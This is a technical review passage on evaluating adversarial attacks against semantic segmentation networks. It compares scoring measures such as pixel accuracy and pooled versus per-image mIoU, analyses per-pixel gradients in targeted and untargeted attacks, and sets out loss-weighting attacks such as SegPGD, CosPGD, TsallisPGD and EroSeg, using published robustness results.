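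An attack designed for one of these measures is not necessarily the best at it. Croce and colleagues compared their fixed-budget attacks with the attack that Rony and colleagues designed for the 99% criterion, using 160 VOC images. The attacks performed similarly on an ordinary network. But on a robust network at ε = 32, a fixed-budget attack with 300 steps caused 99% of pixels to be misclassified in every image, while the specialised attack with 500 steps failed on 77% of the images. The smallest perturbation that an attack finds is therefore only an upper limit on the smallest one that exists, and for robust networks it may be far too high.

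### The dispute over mIoU

Rony and colleagues object to mIoU as a measure of attacks because it is "biased towards small regions" and does not show how many pixels the attacker has converted. An inequality that Croce and colleagues derive for another purpose makes the bias explicit. Leaving the false positives out of the denominator can only raise the IoU, so

IoUₖ = TPₖ / (TPₖ + FPₖ + FNₖ) ≤ TPₖ / (TPₖ + FNₖ) = TPₖ / Nₖ

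where Nₖ is the number of pixels that truly belong to class k. Averaged over classes, the right-hand side is an accuracy in which each correct pixel of class k has the weight 1/Nₖ. In the image of 90 and 10 pixels, one object pixel weighs as much as nine background pixels. The inequality is sometimes loose, since it gives 0.5 for the all-object result, where the mIoU is 0.05.

Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, make what sounds like the opposite complaint, that mIoU hides errors on small objects. Their target is the way researchers combine images. The standard method adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives of a class over the whole test set, and only then divides. With n as the index of the image and M as the number of images,

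pooled mIoU = (1/K) Σₖ (Σₙ TPₖₙ) / (Σₙ (TPₖₙ + FPₖₙ + FNₖₙ))

They propose to report a second score as well, which divides first and then averages over images:

per-image mIoU = (1/(M·K)) Σₙ Σₖ TPₖₙ / (TPₖₙ + FPₖₙ + FNₖₙ)

Suppose one photograph contains a bird of 1,000 pixels and another a bird of 10 pixels, and an attack erases only the small bird. The pooled IoU for birds is 1,000/1,010, or 0.99, while the average of the two images' IoUs is 0.5.

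Both complaints are correct because they concern different comparisons. Pooled mIoU gives a pixel of a rare class more weight than one of a common class, as Rony and colleagues say. Within one class, it gives a large object more weight than a small one, as Halmosi and colleagues say.

The second effect can change whether a network is judged robust. Halmosi and colleagues attacked two adversarially trained VOC networks at ε = 8 and kept the strongest of ten attacks on each image. One network, from Croce and colleagues, had a small ("tiny") backbone, the part that extracts image features. The other was Halmosi and colleagues' own PSPNet, trained only on adversarial examples from SegPGD, a variant of PGD for segmentation.

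| Network | | Pixel accuracy | Pooled mIoU | Per-image mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and colleagues, tiny | Clean | 92.75 | 72.09 | 74.07 |
| | Attacked | 71.84 | 32.79 | 13.20 |
| PSPNet trained with SegPGD | Clean | 79.12 | 23.27 | 36.10 |
| | Attacked | 46.15 | 5.88 | 13.31 |

Under attack, the first network's pooled mIoU is more than five times the second's, but their per-image mIoUs are equal. The first network has the higher IoU ratio when it is computed from pooled scores (45% against 25%), but the lower one when it is computed from per-image scores (18% against 37%).

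Halmosi and colleagues suggest that the first network has learned to be robust on large objects at the expense of small ones. The predicted label maps support this. In one of their examples, the attacks erase small birds completely but leave much of a large bird.

A single wrong pixel can sharply lower per-image mIoU. Most VOC photographs contain only a few of the 21 classes. The IoU of a class that is neither present nor predicted is 0/0, so an evaluation program has to skip it. If the program skips only these classes, an absent class that is predicted at even one pixel enters the average with an IoU of 0. In the image of 90 and 10 pixels, relabeling one background pixel as "chair" lowers the mIoU from 1.00 to 0.66, although 99 of the 100 labels are correct. Part of a low per-image score may therefore reflect scattered false labels rather than lost objects.

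An average over images can still hide a few complete failures. *RankSEG-RMA* (2025), a paper on ordinary segmentation rather than attacks, sorts images by mIoU and averages only the worst 5% or 10%. The same score would suit robustness tests, where the worst images matter most. Halmosi and colleagues also recommend looking at the whole distribution.

The dispute matters mainly for at least partly robust networks and for small perturbations. At ε = 8, the ten attacks of Halmosi and colleagues reduced ordinary networks to 0.00 on all three measures.

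### Keeping the strongest of several attacks

A network that withstands one attack may fail under another, so testing with only one tends to overstate robustness. Croce and colleagues address this with the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA). It runs three attacks with different loss functions, each for 300 steps, and keeps the most damaging result for each image.

For pixel accuracy, the selection is simple, because the lowest accuracy on each image also gives the lowest average. Pooled mIoU is harder. Choosing a different attack for one image changes both the numerators and the denominators of the pooled fractions, so the best choice for that image depends on the choices for all the others. Croce and colleagues settle for an approximate search:

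1. Start with the single attack that gives the lowest mIoU over the whole test set, and use it for every image.
2. Go through the images in random order. For each one, switch to another attack if this lowers the pooled mIoU.
3. Repeat until a full round brings no improvement, which typically takes five to ten rounds.

The search takes very little extra computation, since it only uses the pixel counts from attacks that have already run. It may stop at a selection that no single switch can improve, even when a better combination exists.

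On the robust VOC network at ε = 8, the lowest accuracy under any single attack was 73.9 and the lowest mIoU was 38.4. SEA lowered these to 71.7 and 34.6, so different images must be vulnerable to different attacks. The two SEA scores come from separate selections, so no single set of altered images may produce both.

SEA takes 900 steps per image, while each attack it contains takes 300, so the comparison is not quite fair. But the extra steps are unlikely to explain the gain. When Croce and colleagues increased each attack from 300 to 500 steps, accuracy and mIoU fell by only about 0.1.

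Halmosi and colleagues combined ten attacks, including a version of SEA with four loss functions. On a Cityscapes network trained only on adversarial examples, the strongest single attack reduced per-image mIoU to 17.15, and the combination reduced it to 15.86. On the tiny network of Croce and colleagues, the ten attacks achieved little more than SEA. Accuracy was 71.84, compared with 71.7 under SEA, and pooled mIoU was 32.79, compared with 34.6. These small differences mean little because the two groups scaled and cropped the images differently.

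Even an ensemble gives only an upper limit on robustness. SEA uses only white-box attacks, and Croce and colleagues warn that it may overrate a defence that works by making gradients uninformative. SEA also tests networks rather than attack goals. All its attacks are untargeted, and comparing two targets requires the separate score for each.

### Scoring background and void pixels

Evaluations exclude void pixels from N and from the counts of true and false positives, so an attack's measured strength does not depend on whether it changes the predictions there.

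In the supplement to their 2024 paper, Halmosi and colleagues use the confusing term "background (void) class" for the Cityscapes pixels they leave out. The term is harmless on Cityscapes, but on VOC a reader who treated "background" and "void" as equivalent would discard the background, which makes up 74% of the pixels in the validation set.

This large share makes pixel accuracy misleading on VOC. A program that labelled every pixel as background would score 74%, more than the tiny network's 71.84% under attack. Its pooled mIoU would be only about 3.5%, because 20 of the 21 classes would score zero.

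Halmosi and colleagues therefore also compute their scores on object pixels alone. Excluding the background lowers accuracy under attack from 71.84 to 52.99 for the tiny network, and from 46.15 to 9.06 for the PSPNet trained with SegPGD. The PSPNet evidently resists the attack almost only on background pixels.

Leaving out the background changes the scores on clean images too. For an ordinary network with the same tiny backbone, it raises pooled mIoU from 72.49 to 80.55, because object labels on background pixels no longer count as errors. The same change lowers per-image mIoU from 73.33 to 43.10, presumably because the average no longer includes the class that the network finds easiest.

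Croce and colleagues' demand for robustness at every pixel makes sense only if the network has a background class. Without one, the network has to give each background pixel an object label. All of these labels are wrong, so there is no correct prediction at those pixels for an attack to change or a defence to preserve.

An experiment on ADE20K tested whether adding a background class makes the network worse at its main task. One network learned the 150 object classes, and the other learned these plus background. Both were evaluated on the 150 classes, ignoring the second network's background score. Pixel accuracy was 80.4 for the first and 80.2 for the second, and mIoU was 43.8 for both. Adversarially trained versions also differed little, with accuracies of 76.6 and 76.4 and mIoU of 37.8 and 37.5. When the evaluation includes background pixels, the second network without adversarial training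 reaches only 75.5 accuracy and 41.1 mIoU. Its lower published result is therefore due to the scoring, and training with background barely affects performance on the 150 classes.

### Scoring a targeted attack

Some papers report the share of wrong pixels for targeted attacks too. This understates the attacker's success wherever the target is also the correct label. If the target map matches the correct labels on a share q of the pixels, an attack that produces the target map perfectly makes only 1 − q of the pixels wrong. In the image with 90 background pixels and 10 other pixels, a perfect all-background attack has an untargeted success rate of 10%. Over the VOC validation set, the rate would be 26%.

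The error is especially serious when comparing targets. The least likely class at a pixel is hardly ever the correct one, so a perfect attack toward it makes nearly 100% of the pixels wrong. Counting wrong pixels would therefore make the background seem a much harder target than the least likely class, even if both attacks produced exactly the desired map. Measuring mIoU against the correct labels has the same fault, since the perfect background attack in the example still leaves an mIoU of 0.45.

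Counting wrong pixels can also overstate an attack's success. The attack that labels every pixel of the example image as object makes 90% of the labels wrong but produces none of the background labels the attacker wanted.

The targeted success rate avoids both errors but needs a baseline, because the untouched example image already matches the all-background target at 90% of its pixels. An attack that ends at 70%, like the one that turns 20 background pixels into object, has moved the prediction away from the target. A fairer score would be the share of pixels that the attack converts to the target, counting only those whose original prediction differs from it. The attack that erases the object would then score 100%, and the untouched image 0%.

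Measuring success with a threshold still requires a baseline. If the objects in a photograph cover less than 1% of the scored pixels and the network labels the rest as background, the image meets the 99% criterion for an all-background target before the attack, so its smallest perturbation is zero.

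## Why moving away from a label differs from moving toward one

Although the update rules for untargeted and targeted attacks look symmetric, they differ in which pixels have the most influence on the next step. In an untargeted attack, these are the pixels that are already wrong, while in a targeted attack they are the pixels still far from the target. This difference comes from the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits.

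### The gradient at a single pixel

Let r be the label in the loss at one pixel, whether the attacker wants to avoid it or reach it. Putting the softmax formula into the cross-entropy gives

ℓ = −log pᵣ = −zᵣ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

When a logit zₖ rises slightly, the last term rises at the rate exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is pₖ. The term −zᵣ changes only if k is the label itself, and then at the rate −1. Therefore

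∂ℓ/∂zₖ = pₖ − 1 if k = r, and pₖ otherwise

In vector form, the gradient is the list of probabilities minus the one-hot label, which has 1 at position r and 0 everywhere else. Croce and colleagues use the same formula, and *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) describes it as "prediction - target".

The length of this vector measures how strongly the pixel pulls on its own logits:

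length² = (1 − pᵣ)² + Σₖ≠ᵣ pₖ²

The probabilities in the last sum add up to 1 − pᵣ. Their squares have the smallest sum when all the other classes are equally likely, and the largest when a single class has everything. With K classes, this gives

√(K/(K−1)) · (1 − pᵣ) ≤ length ≤ √2 · (1 − pᵣ)

Croce and colleagues prove the lower limit. The upper limit follows from the same formula and is slightly tighter than theirs. The factor on the left is about 1.03 for the 19 classes of Cityscapes and 1.02 for the 21 of VOC, so the length is always between about 1 and 1.41 times the total probability that the network gives to the other classes. The length is close to zero when the network gives the label a probability near one, and largest when that probability is near zero.

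Unlike the loss, the gradient at each pixel has a maximum length. If the probability of the correct class falls from 0.02 to 0.0001, the loss at that pixel rises from 3.9 to 9.2, but the gradient's length can never exceed 1.41 and is already close to that at 0.02. The few extremely wrong pixels that can dominate the averaged loss therefore cannot dominate its gradient unless they respond unusually strongly to changes in the image. The direction of the next step depends more on the number of wrong pixels than on the size of their errors.

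### Two pixels under three attacks

Take two pixels and three classes, with class 1 correct at both. At pixel A the network gives the probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), so A is confidently correct. At pixel B it gives (0.02, 0.97, 0.01), so the attack has already flipped B to class 2. The formula gives these gradients:

| Attack | Gradient at A | Length | Gradient at B | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
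| Untargeted, away from class 1 | (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.024 | (−0.98, 0.97, 0.01) | 1.38 |
| Targeted, toward class 2 | (0.98, −0.99, 0.01) | 1.39 | (0.02, −0.03, 0.01) | 0.037 |
| Targeted, toward class 3 | (0.98, 0.01, −0.99) | 1.39 | (0.02, 0.97, −0.99) | 1.39 |

In the untargeted attack, B contributes 56 times as much to the gradient as A, although only A still needs to change. With class 2 as the target, A contributes 37 times as much as B. With class 3 as the target, both contribute equally, because B is misclassified, but not as class 3.

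The untargeted attack follows the gradient, so at A it lowers the logit of class 1 and raises the other two in proportion to their probabilities; if one were more likely, it would get the larger push. The targeted attack goes against the gradient, so it raises the target's logit and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities. Almost all of the downward push therefore falls on the class the network currently predicts.

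In an untargeted attack, a few misclassified pixels can outweigh all the others. Suppose 98,000 pixels of an image are like A and 2,000 are like B. The lengths total about 2,400 for the first group and 2,760 for the second, so 2% of the pixels supply more than half of the total. The imbalance grows during the attack because each newly flipped pixel gains influence. In a targeted attack, by contrast, pixels whose predictions are far from the target all start with lengths between about 1 and 1.41, and they lose influence as they approach it.

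### From many logits to one sign

Croce and colleagues write the gradient with respect to the image as a sum over all pixels i and classes k. For the averaged cross-entropy it becomes

∇ₓL = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ gᵢₖ · ∇ₓzᵢₖ

where gᵢₖ is the logit gradient from above and ∇ₓzᵢₖ says how that logit responds to each colour value of the image. I-FGSM takes the sign only after this summation. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, point out that the overall scale of the loss therefore has no effect. Halving every pixel's contribution leaves all the signs as they were. Halving the contributions of some pixels may reverse a sign.

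Suppose that raising one colour value by one level changes the logits of A by (−0.1, +0.1, 0) and those of B by (+0.1, −0.1, 0). Multiplying each change by the matching entry of the gradient and adding up gives the effect on the loss:

| Attack | Through A | Through B | Sum | Step taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, away from class 1 | +0.003 | −0.195 | −0.192 | lower the value |
| Targeted, toward class 2 | −0.197 | +0.005 | −0.192 | raise the value |

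The two sums are equal because the effects on A and B are exact opposites, but the targeted attack steps against the gradient.

The untargeted step raises the loss by making B more wrong, but it also makes A more confidently correct, so no additional pixel comes closer to flipping. It would take 65 pixels like A to balance one like B. The targeted step moves A toward class 2 and sets B back slightly. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an untargeted attack can increase its loss without getting closer to misclassifying more pixels.

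Croce and colleagues draw the same conclusion in general terms: flipped pixels strongly influence each update and may in the worst case keep the remaining ones from flipping. Gu and colleagues looked for this effect by attacking an adversarially trained PSPNet on VOC and recording the loss of correctly and incorrectly classified pixels separately at each step. The incorrectly classified pixels made up most of the total loss during the attack. This evidence is indirect because they plotted losses rather than gradients. As shown above, a few pixels can account for much of a loss without having a matching share of the gradient.

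When the attack uses true labels, the pixels that the network misclassifies on the clean image contribute large gradients from the first step. Gu and colleagues give this as one reason why ordinary PGD starts slowly. When the attack uses the network's predictions as labels, every pixel starts with its label as the most likely class, so no pixel counts as wrong until the attack changes its prediction.

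Some of the gradient from the flipped pixels is still useful, however, because it keeps them misclassified. Gu and colleagues found that if the attack ignores these pixels completely, some of them become correct again after a few steps. Losses designed to correct the imbalance therefore have to do more than ignore the misclassified pixels.

### When the target is reached

The gradient of a targeted attack becomes small at pixels that have reached the target, but in theory never exactly zero. Metzen and colleagues were concerned that the attack would keep raising the confidence at these pixels at the expense of the rest. They therefore set the loss to zero wherever the network already predicts the target with a confidence above 0.75. At that threshold, the gradient's length is still about 0.26 to 0.35, roughly a quarter of its maximum, so a large area that has only just reached the target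 can still outweigh a small area that has not.

Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, studied the vanishing gradient on image classifiers, where it is a nuisance. With two classes, the probability of the target depends only on its lead over the other class:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−lead))

When the target's logit leads by 6, its probability is already 0.998 and the cross-entropy gradient has almost disappeared. Weng and colleagues tracked the logits of 50 adversarial images made on ResNet-50. With cross-entropy, the target's lead grew quickly in the first few steps and then stopped growing, even as the attack continued. The images fooled ResNet-50, but the limited lead made them less effective against other networks.

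A classifier makes only one prediction per image, so an attack can't make further progress once the gradient vanishes. A segmentation network predicts a class for every pixel, and when the gradient vanishes at one pixel, the others determine the direction of the step. The vanishing gradient that limits a targeted attack on a classifier should therefore help a targeted attack on a segmentation network, at least when the attacker has access to that network and does not need the attack to transfer to another.

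### Gradient masking

Small gradients can also make a network look robust when it is not. In gradient masking, attacks that rely on gradients fail because the gradients give no useful direction, even though harmful perturbations exist within the budget.

This can happen through rounding. I-FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient should work as well as a large one. But computers usually store these numbers in single precision, which cannot represent values much smaller than 2⁻¹²⁷. If the correct logit leads all the others by more than about 88, their probabilities round to zero and the gradient becomes exactly zero, so its sign gives no direction.

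*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* demonstrates this on a classifier of small photographs. The network labelled 81.3% of the images correctly, and PGD on the cross-entropy, with a budget of about 8 levels, reduced this only to 78.9%. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero. When the attack used the difference between two logits instead of the cross-entropy, accuracy fell to about 40%. Dividing all logits by a constant before computing the cross-entropy also made the attack far more effective. This changes none of the network's predictions, so the apparent robustness came from the scale of the logits.

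Gradient masking can arise even in networks that weren't designed to resist attacks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in ordinary networks trained to tell marked from unmarked ballot ovals, and overcomes them with a loss based on logit differences.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that gradient masking does not affect black-box attacks, because they never use the network's gradients. An attacker with full access can do everything a black-box attacker can and more, so white-box attacks should do at least as much damage. If they do less, the gradients are probably at fault.

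### The conditional random field experiment

The logit gradient implies that if a network becomes more confident without becoming more robust, untargeted attacks should weaken, while attacks toward an unlikely class should work as well as before. Several years before the analysis by Croce and colleagues, Arnab and colleagues did an experiment that can test this prediction.

Arnab and colleagues studied the conditional random field (CRF), a model that revises the labels of all pixels together and tends to give the same label to pixels that are close to each other or similar in colour. CRF-RNN is FCN-8s with a CRF added as extra layers, trained as a single network. On clean VOC images it has an mIoU of 72.8, compared with 68.7 for the FCN-8s they trained themselves.

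CRF-RNN was much more robust than FCN-8s to untargeted FGSM and I-FGSM. Arnab and colleagues first suspected that smoothing was responsible, because adversarial perturbations typically look like fine-grained noise and a CRF filters out fine detail. They tested this by varying the settings that control how strongly the CRF smooths. Wider filters did not make the network more robust, and narrower ones sometimes did, although giving more weight to one of the smoothing terms tended to help.

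Confidence was a better predictor of robustness to FGSM. The average probability of the predicted class was 95.2% for FCN-8s and 99.1% for CRF-RNN. Entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities are spread, was 0.13 for FCN-8s and 0.025 for CRF-RNN. Among CRF-RNN versions with different settings, the more confident ones also withstood FGSM better.

Two further tests showed that most of this robustness was only apparent. Arnab and colleagues computed FGSM perturbations on FCN-8s, which has no CRF, and applied them to CRF-RNN. These did more damage than perturbations computed on CRF-RNN itself, a warning sign of gradient masking. They also attacked both networks with the least likely class as the target, in one step and in several, and the networks barely differed in robustness. They write in their discussion that the CRF gives no benefit against "untargeted" attacks, but their results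 show that they must have meant targeted ones.

A rough check using the confidence figures suggests that the CRF sharply reduced the untargeted gradient but left the targeted one almost unchanged, which is consistent with the results. The average probability outside the predicted class fell from 4.8% for FCN-8s to 0.9% for CRF-RNN. By the limits derived above, the average length of the untargeted logit gradient was between 0.049 and 0.068 for FCN-8s and between 0.009 and 0.013 for CRF-RNN, a reduction by a factor of roughly four to seven. The least likely of VOC's 21 classes can have at most a twentieth of the remaining probability, or 0.24% on average for FCN-8s and less for CRF-RNN. The targeted gradient therefore had an average length between 1.02 and 1.41 in both networks.

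The targeted attack succeeded even though its gradients had to pass backward through the same CRF layers to reach the image. If those layers had blocked the gradients, the targeted attack would have failed too, so blocked gradients don't explain the untargeted attack's failure.

FCN-8s and CRF-RNN are imperfectly matched because Arnab and colleagues trained the first and downloaded the second. They repeated the comparison on DeepLab v2, where the CRF is a separate processing step after the network. All three findings held: the CRF seemed to protect against untargeted attacks, perturbations made without it did more damage, and it gave no protection against targeted attacks. This comparison is cleaner and also rules out joint training as the cause of these results.

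Arnab and colleagues attribute the masking to the smaller loss that comes with higher confidence. This cannot be the whole explanation, because shrinking all gradients by the same factor changes no signs. Either many gradients were rounded to exactly zero, or the CRF reduced some pixels' gradients much more than others' and so changed which pixels determine the sign. The second is plausible because a CRF could make the interior of an object almost certain while leaving its edges uncertain. Arnab and colleagues report only averages, which fit both explanations. Counting the zeros in the gradient, as was done for the classifier of small photographs, would help distinguish them.

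### From logits to labels

The lengths in the two-pixel example are those of gradients with respect to logits, but the attacker changes colour values. The gradient with respect to a colour value also depends on the factor ∇ₓzᵢₖ, which differs from pixel to pixel. If A's logits responded 100 times as strongly to the colour value as assumed above, A would contribute 0.3 to the untargeted sum and outweigh B's 0.195. A pixel with a long logit gradient is likely, but not certain, to decide the sign. None of the experiments described here measured how much each pixel contributes to the gradient with respect to the image.

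Flipping some pixels can also make others easier to flip. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* describes an attack that starts with correctly classified pixels with low confidence and spreads to more stable ones, to overcome the correcting influence of context. If flipping the easy pixels weakens the context that supports the difficult ones, an untargeted attack may benefit from pushing further on pixels it has already flipped. Adding up each pixel's separate contribution at a single step does not capture this possible benefit.

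An attack can also have a strong gradient while still being far from its goal. For a pixel with class probabilities of 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001, an untargeted attack succeeds once the second class overtakes the first, which means closing a gap of 2.2 between their logits. An attack toward the least likely class starts with a gradient about ten times as large but has to close a gap of 9.1.

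## Untargeted attacks that weight pixels unequally

Several attacks keep the sign step of I-FGSM and change only the loss, so that pixels the network still labels correctly have more influence on each step. They can all be described as multiplying the cross-entropy gradient at each pixel by a weight. In the simplest case the weight appears directly in the loss:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ · (−log pᵢ(yᵢ))

Plain I-FGSM gives every pixel a weight of 1. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because the sign step discards the overall scale of the loss.

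### Weights for correct and wrong pixels

SegPGD, the attack of Gu and colleagues, uses one weight for correct pixels and another for wrong ones. At step t of an attack with T steps,

w = 1 − λ if the pixel is correct, and w = λ if it is wrong, with λ = (t − 1) / (2T)

In a ten-step attack, λ rises linearly from 0 at the first step to 0.25 at the sixth and 0.45 at the last. The attack starts with only the correctly classified pixels and ends by weighting all pixels almost equally, to keep flipped pixels from reverting. Gu and colleagues found that fixed values of λ, such as 0.1 or 0.3, were less effective than this linear schedule, and that two curved schedules worked about as well as it did.

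Masked cross-entropy, from Croce and colleagues, keeps λ at 0 throughout, so misclassified pixels never count toward the loss. Gu and colleagues had rejected this setting, but in Croce and colleagues' experiments it gave the lowest pixel accuracy of five single attacks in 11 of 18 cases. Step size may explain the disagreement. Gu and colleagues took fixed steps of about 2.6 levels within a budget of 8, so a single step can easily make a misclassified pixel correct again. Croce and colleagues used APGD, which can shrink its steps.

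A masked loss drops whenever a pixel flips and leaves the sum, which could mislead APGD, so Croce and colleagues apply the mask only when they compute the gradient. For attacks on mIoU, they also use a balanced version that divides each pixel's weight by the number of training pixels in its class.

### Weights that follow confidence

A mask changes abruptly when a label flips, and it treats a barely wrong pixel like a hopelessly wrong one. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, replace it with a smooth weight, the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label:

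w = p(y) / √(Σₖ pₖ²)

The weight is close to 1 where the network is confidently correct and close to 0 where it is confidently wrong. The weighting works as intended only if the attack treats the weight as a constant when computing the gradient. With two classes, the product of the weight and the cross-entropy is largest when the correct class has a probability of about 0.42, so an attack that differentiated the whole product would push confidently wrong pixels back toward the correct label.

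Croce and colleagues also propose an attack that replaces cross-entropy with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here the distributions are the network's prediction and the one-hot label. From the derivative that they give, the gradient equals the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

w = ½ · p(y) · log((1 + p(y)) / p(y))

This weight also falls to zero as the probability of the correct class does, so confidently wrong pixels lose their influence without a mask.

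TsallisPGD, by Matyasko and colleagues, makes the strength of this effect adjustable. With p as the probability of the correct class, its loss at one pixel is

ℓ = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q)

As q approaches 1, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy. The derivative of ℓ is −p^(−q), which is the cross-entropy derivative −1/p multiplied by p^(1−q). The weight is therefore

w = p^(1−q)

For q below 1, wrong pixels lose influence, and the lower q is, the more they lose. The length of the cross-entropy gradient is roughly proportional to 1 − p, so the length of the weighted gradient is roughly proportional to p^(1−q) · (1 − p). This product is largest at

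p = (1 − q) / (2 − q)

The peak is at 0.75 for q = −2 and at 0.5 for q = 0, and it moves to 0 as q approaches 1. TsallisPGD raises q linearly from −2 to 1 during the attack, so it first gives the most weight to pixels that are classified correctly but without certainty, and ends as plain cross-entropy. Matyasko and colleagues chose this schedule from six candidates using validation images, then used it unchanged in all their tests.

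Pixels A and B from the earlier example show how much the rules differ. A is correct, with a probability of 0.98, and B is already wrong, with a probability of 0.02 for the correct class. The last column multiplies each pixel's weight by the length of its logit gradient and gives the ratio of B's result to A's.

| Rule | Weight at A | Weight at B | Influence of B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
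| Plain cross-entropy | 1 | 1 | 56 |
| SegPGD, first step | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| SegPGD, λ = 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 19 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.34 | 0.039 | 6.4 |
| CosPGD | 1.00 | 0.021 | 1.2 |
| Tsallis, q = 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 8.0 |
| Tsallis, q = 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1.1 |
| Tsallis, q = −2 | 0.94 | 0.000008 | 0.0005 |

Although these attacks were developed separately, CosPGD behaves almost like the Tsallis loss with q = 0, and the Jensen-Shannon loss resembles q = 0.5. Matyasko and colleagues report that, on the robust VOC network of Croce and colleagues at ε = 12, q = 0 reduced pixel accuracy to 34.2% and CosPGD to 34.6%, while q = 0.5 reduced it to 38.5% and the Jensen-Shannon loss to 38.4%.

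### The comparison at 300 steps

Matyasko and colleagues tested six attacks on seven networks at three budgets each, using Pascal VOC, Cityscapes and ADE20K. Two of the networks had ordinary training and five had adversarial training. Every attack used the same 300-step APGD procedure with a shrinking budget, so only the loss differed. On the robust VOC network, the attacks left these scores (pixel accuracy / mIoU, where lower means a stronger attack):

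| Attack | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 89.0 / 65.5 | 77.2 / 45.8 | 53.1 / 23.2 |
| SegPGD | 88.7 / 64.7 | 73.0 / 39.1 | 35.9 / 11.6 |
| CosPGD | 88.8 / 65.0 | 73.1 / 40.1 | 34.6 / 12.6 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 88.7 / 64.8 | 74.0 / 41.5 | 38.4 / 15.2 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 89.2 / 65.8 | 73.8 / 40.4 | 31.5 / 10.1 |
| TsallisPGD | 88.7 / 64.7 | 72.8 / 39.0 | 30.7 / 9.7 |

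At ε = 4, the budget used in this network's training, the choice of loss changes accuracy by at most half a point, and masked cross-entropy is a slightly weaker attack than plain cross-entropy. At ε = 12, plain cross-entropy leaves the network's accuracy 22 points higher than TsallisPGD does. Using any of the weighted losses removes most of that difference, and TsallisPGD lowers accuracy by only 0.8 points more than masked cross-entropy.

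Across all 21 combinations of network and budget, TsallisPGD had the best average rank, 1.38 for accuracy and 1.57 for mIoU. Masked cross-entropy was second for accuracy (2.43), and CosPGD was second for mIoU (2.57). Plain cross-entropy was last on both, at 5.95 and 5.86.

Other attacks were sometimes stronger than TsallisPGD. On the Cityscapes version of DDC-AT at ε = 1, masked cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 2.7%, CosPGD to 3.0%, the Jensen-Shannon loss to 3.8% and TsallisPGD to 4.1%. Masked cross-entropy was also stronger on the ordinary Cityscapes network at ε = 0.25 (6.5% against 7.2%). On ADE20K at ε = 8, CosPGD gave the lowest mIoU on one network and SegPGD on the other, each by 0.1 points.

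Agnihotri and colleagues independently obtained two of these results. They ran CosPGD and SegPGD on the robust VOC network with 300 steps of APGD and measured 34.6% and 35.9% at ε = 12. Croce and colleagues had earlier reported 56.6% and 45.3% for the same attacks, but they used ordinary PGD for these and ran their own losses with APGD and the shrinking budget. Part of the advantage they reported for the new losses therefore came from the different optimization method.

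Croce and colleagues also computed the CosPGD weight with a sigmoid instead of softmax, which converts each logit to a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others. If a two-class network gives a logit of 4 to the correct class and 8 to the wrong one, the softmax weight is 0.02 and the sigmoid weight is 0.70, so this confidently wrong pixel keeps most of its influence. When Agnihotri and colleagues ran the sigmoid version with APGD, accuracy at ε = 12 was 47.4%, almost 13 points higher than with softmax.

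CosPGD's advantage over SegPGD is mainly speed. In the same experiments at ε = 12, accuracy after 30 steps was 42.1% under CosPGD and 48.3% under SegPGD, but the gap shrank to about one point after 300 steps. At ε = 8, SegPGD reached a lower mIoU than CosPGD after 300 steps.

### Why no fixed q is best everywhere

Matyasko and colleagues also ran the Tsallis loss with q fixed at six values from −3 to 1. On the robust VOC network, accuracy fell most with q = 0.5 at ε = 4, q = 0 at ε = 8 and q = −1 at ε = 12. A robust ADE20K network showed the same pattern. On Cityscapes, where the budgets were much smaller, the best values were q = −2 at ε = 0.25 and q = −1 at ε = 0.5 and ε = 1, though the results for these two values of q never differed by more than half a point.

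Croce and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their own attacks, where the Jensen-Shannon loss does better at small budgets and masked cross-entropy at large ones. Their explanation is that with a small budget, flipped pixels stay close to the boundary between two labels, and some flip back if the attack ignores them. With a large budget, most flipped pixels are far past the boundary, so the attack can ignore them. Raising q gives flipped pixels more weight, so the best q should fall as the budget grows, as it does on VOC and ADE20K.

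The best q also differs between images. Matyasko and colleagues ran the attack on each image with several fixed values of q and kept the most damaging result. This lowered accuracy on the VOC network at ε = 12 to 27.2%, compared with 31.5% for the best single value. Sweeping q from −2 to 1 removes the need to choose a value in advance, but it lowered accuracy only to 30.7%, so it achieves only a small part of the improvement from separate runs.

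### EroSeg and the order of attack

EroSeg, the attack in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, is a masked cross-entropy with a second condition. A pixel counts only if it is correct and its confidence, the probability of the predicted class, is below a threshold τ. The threshold rises with each step t:

τ = 1 − 0.2 · exp(−0.8t)

It starts at 0.8 and reaches 0.91 after one step, 0.98 after three and more than 0.999 after seven. The attack therefore spreads from uncertain to confident pixels almost completely within the first few steps, and then resembles ordinary masking. This approach was motivated by an experiment in which attacking only the pixels with a confidence of 1 had almost no effect.

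EroSeg and TsallisPGD are more alike in their formulas than in their descriptions. Matyasko and colleagues describe TsallisPGD's early steps as aimed at high-confidence pixels, which makes it sound like the opposite of EroSeg, but with q = −2 a pixel's influence peaks at a probability of 0.75, just inside EroSeg's initial threshold. The attacks differ more at the end, when TsallisPGD includes misclassified pixels again and EroSeg still leaves them out.

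EroSeg also gives object pixels a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3. This weighting suits mIoU, the paper's only measure of success, because 20 of the 21 VOC classes are objects. It might do less well on pixel accuracy, as the balanced loss of Croce and colleagues did.

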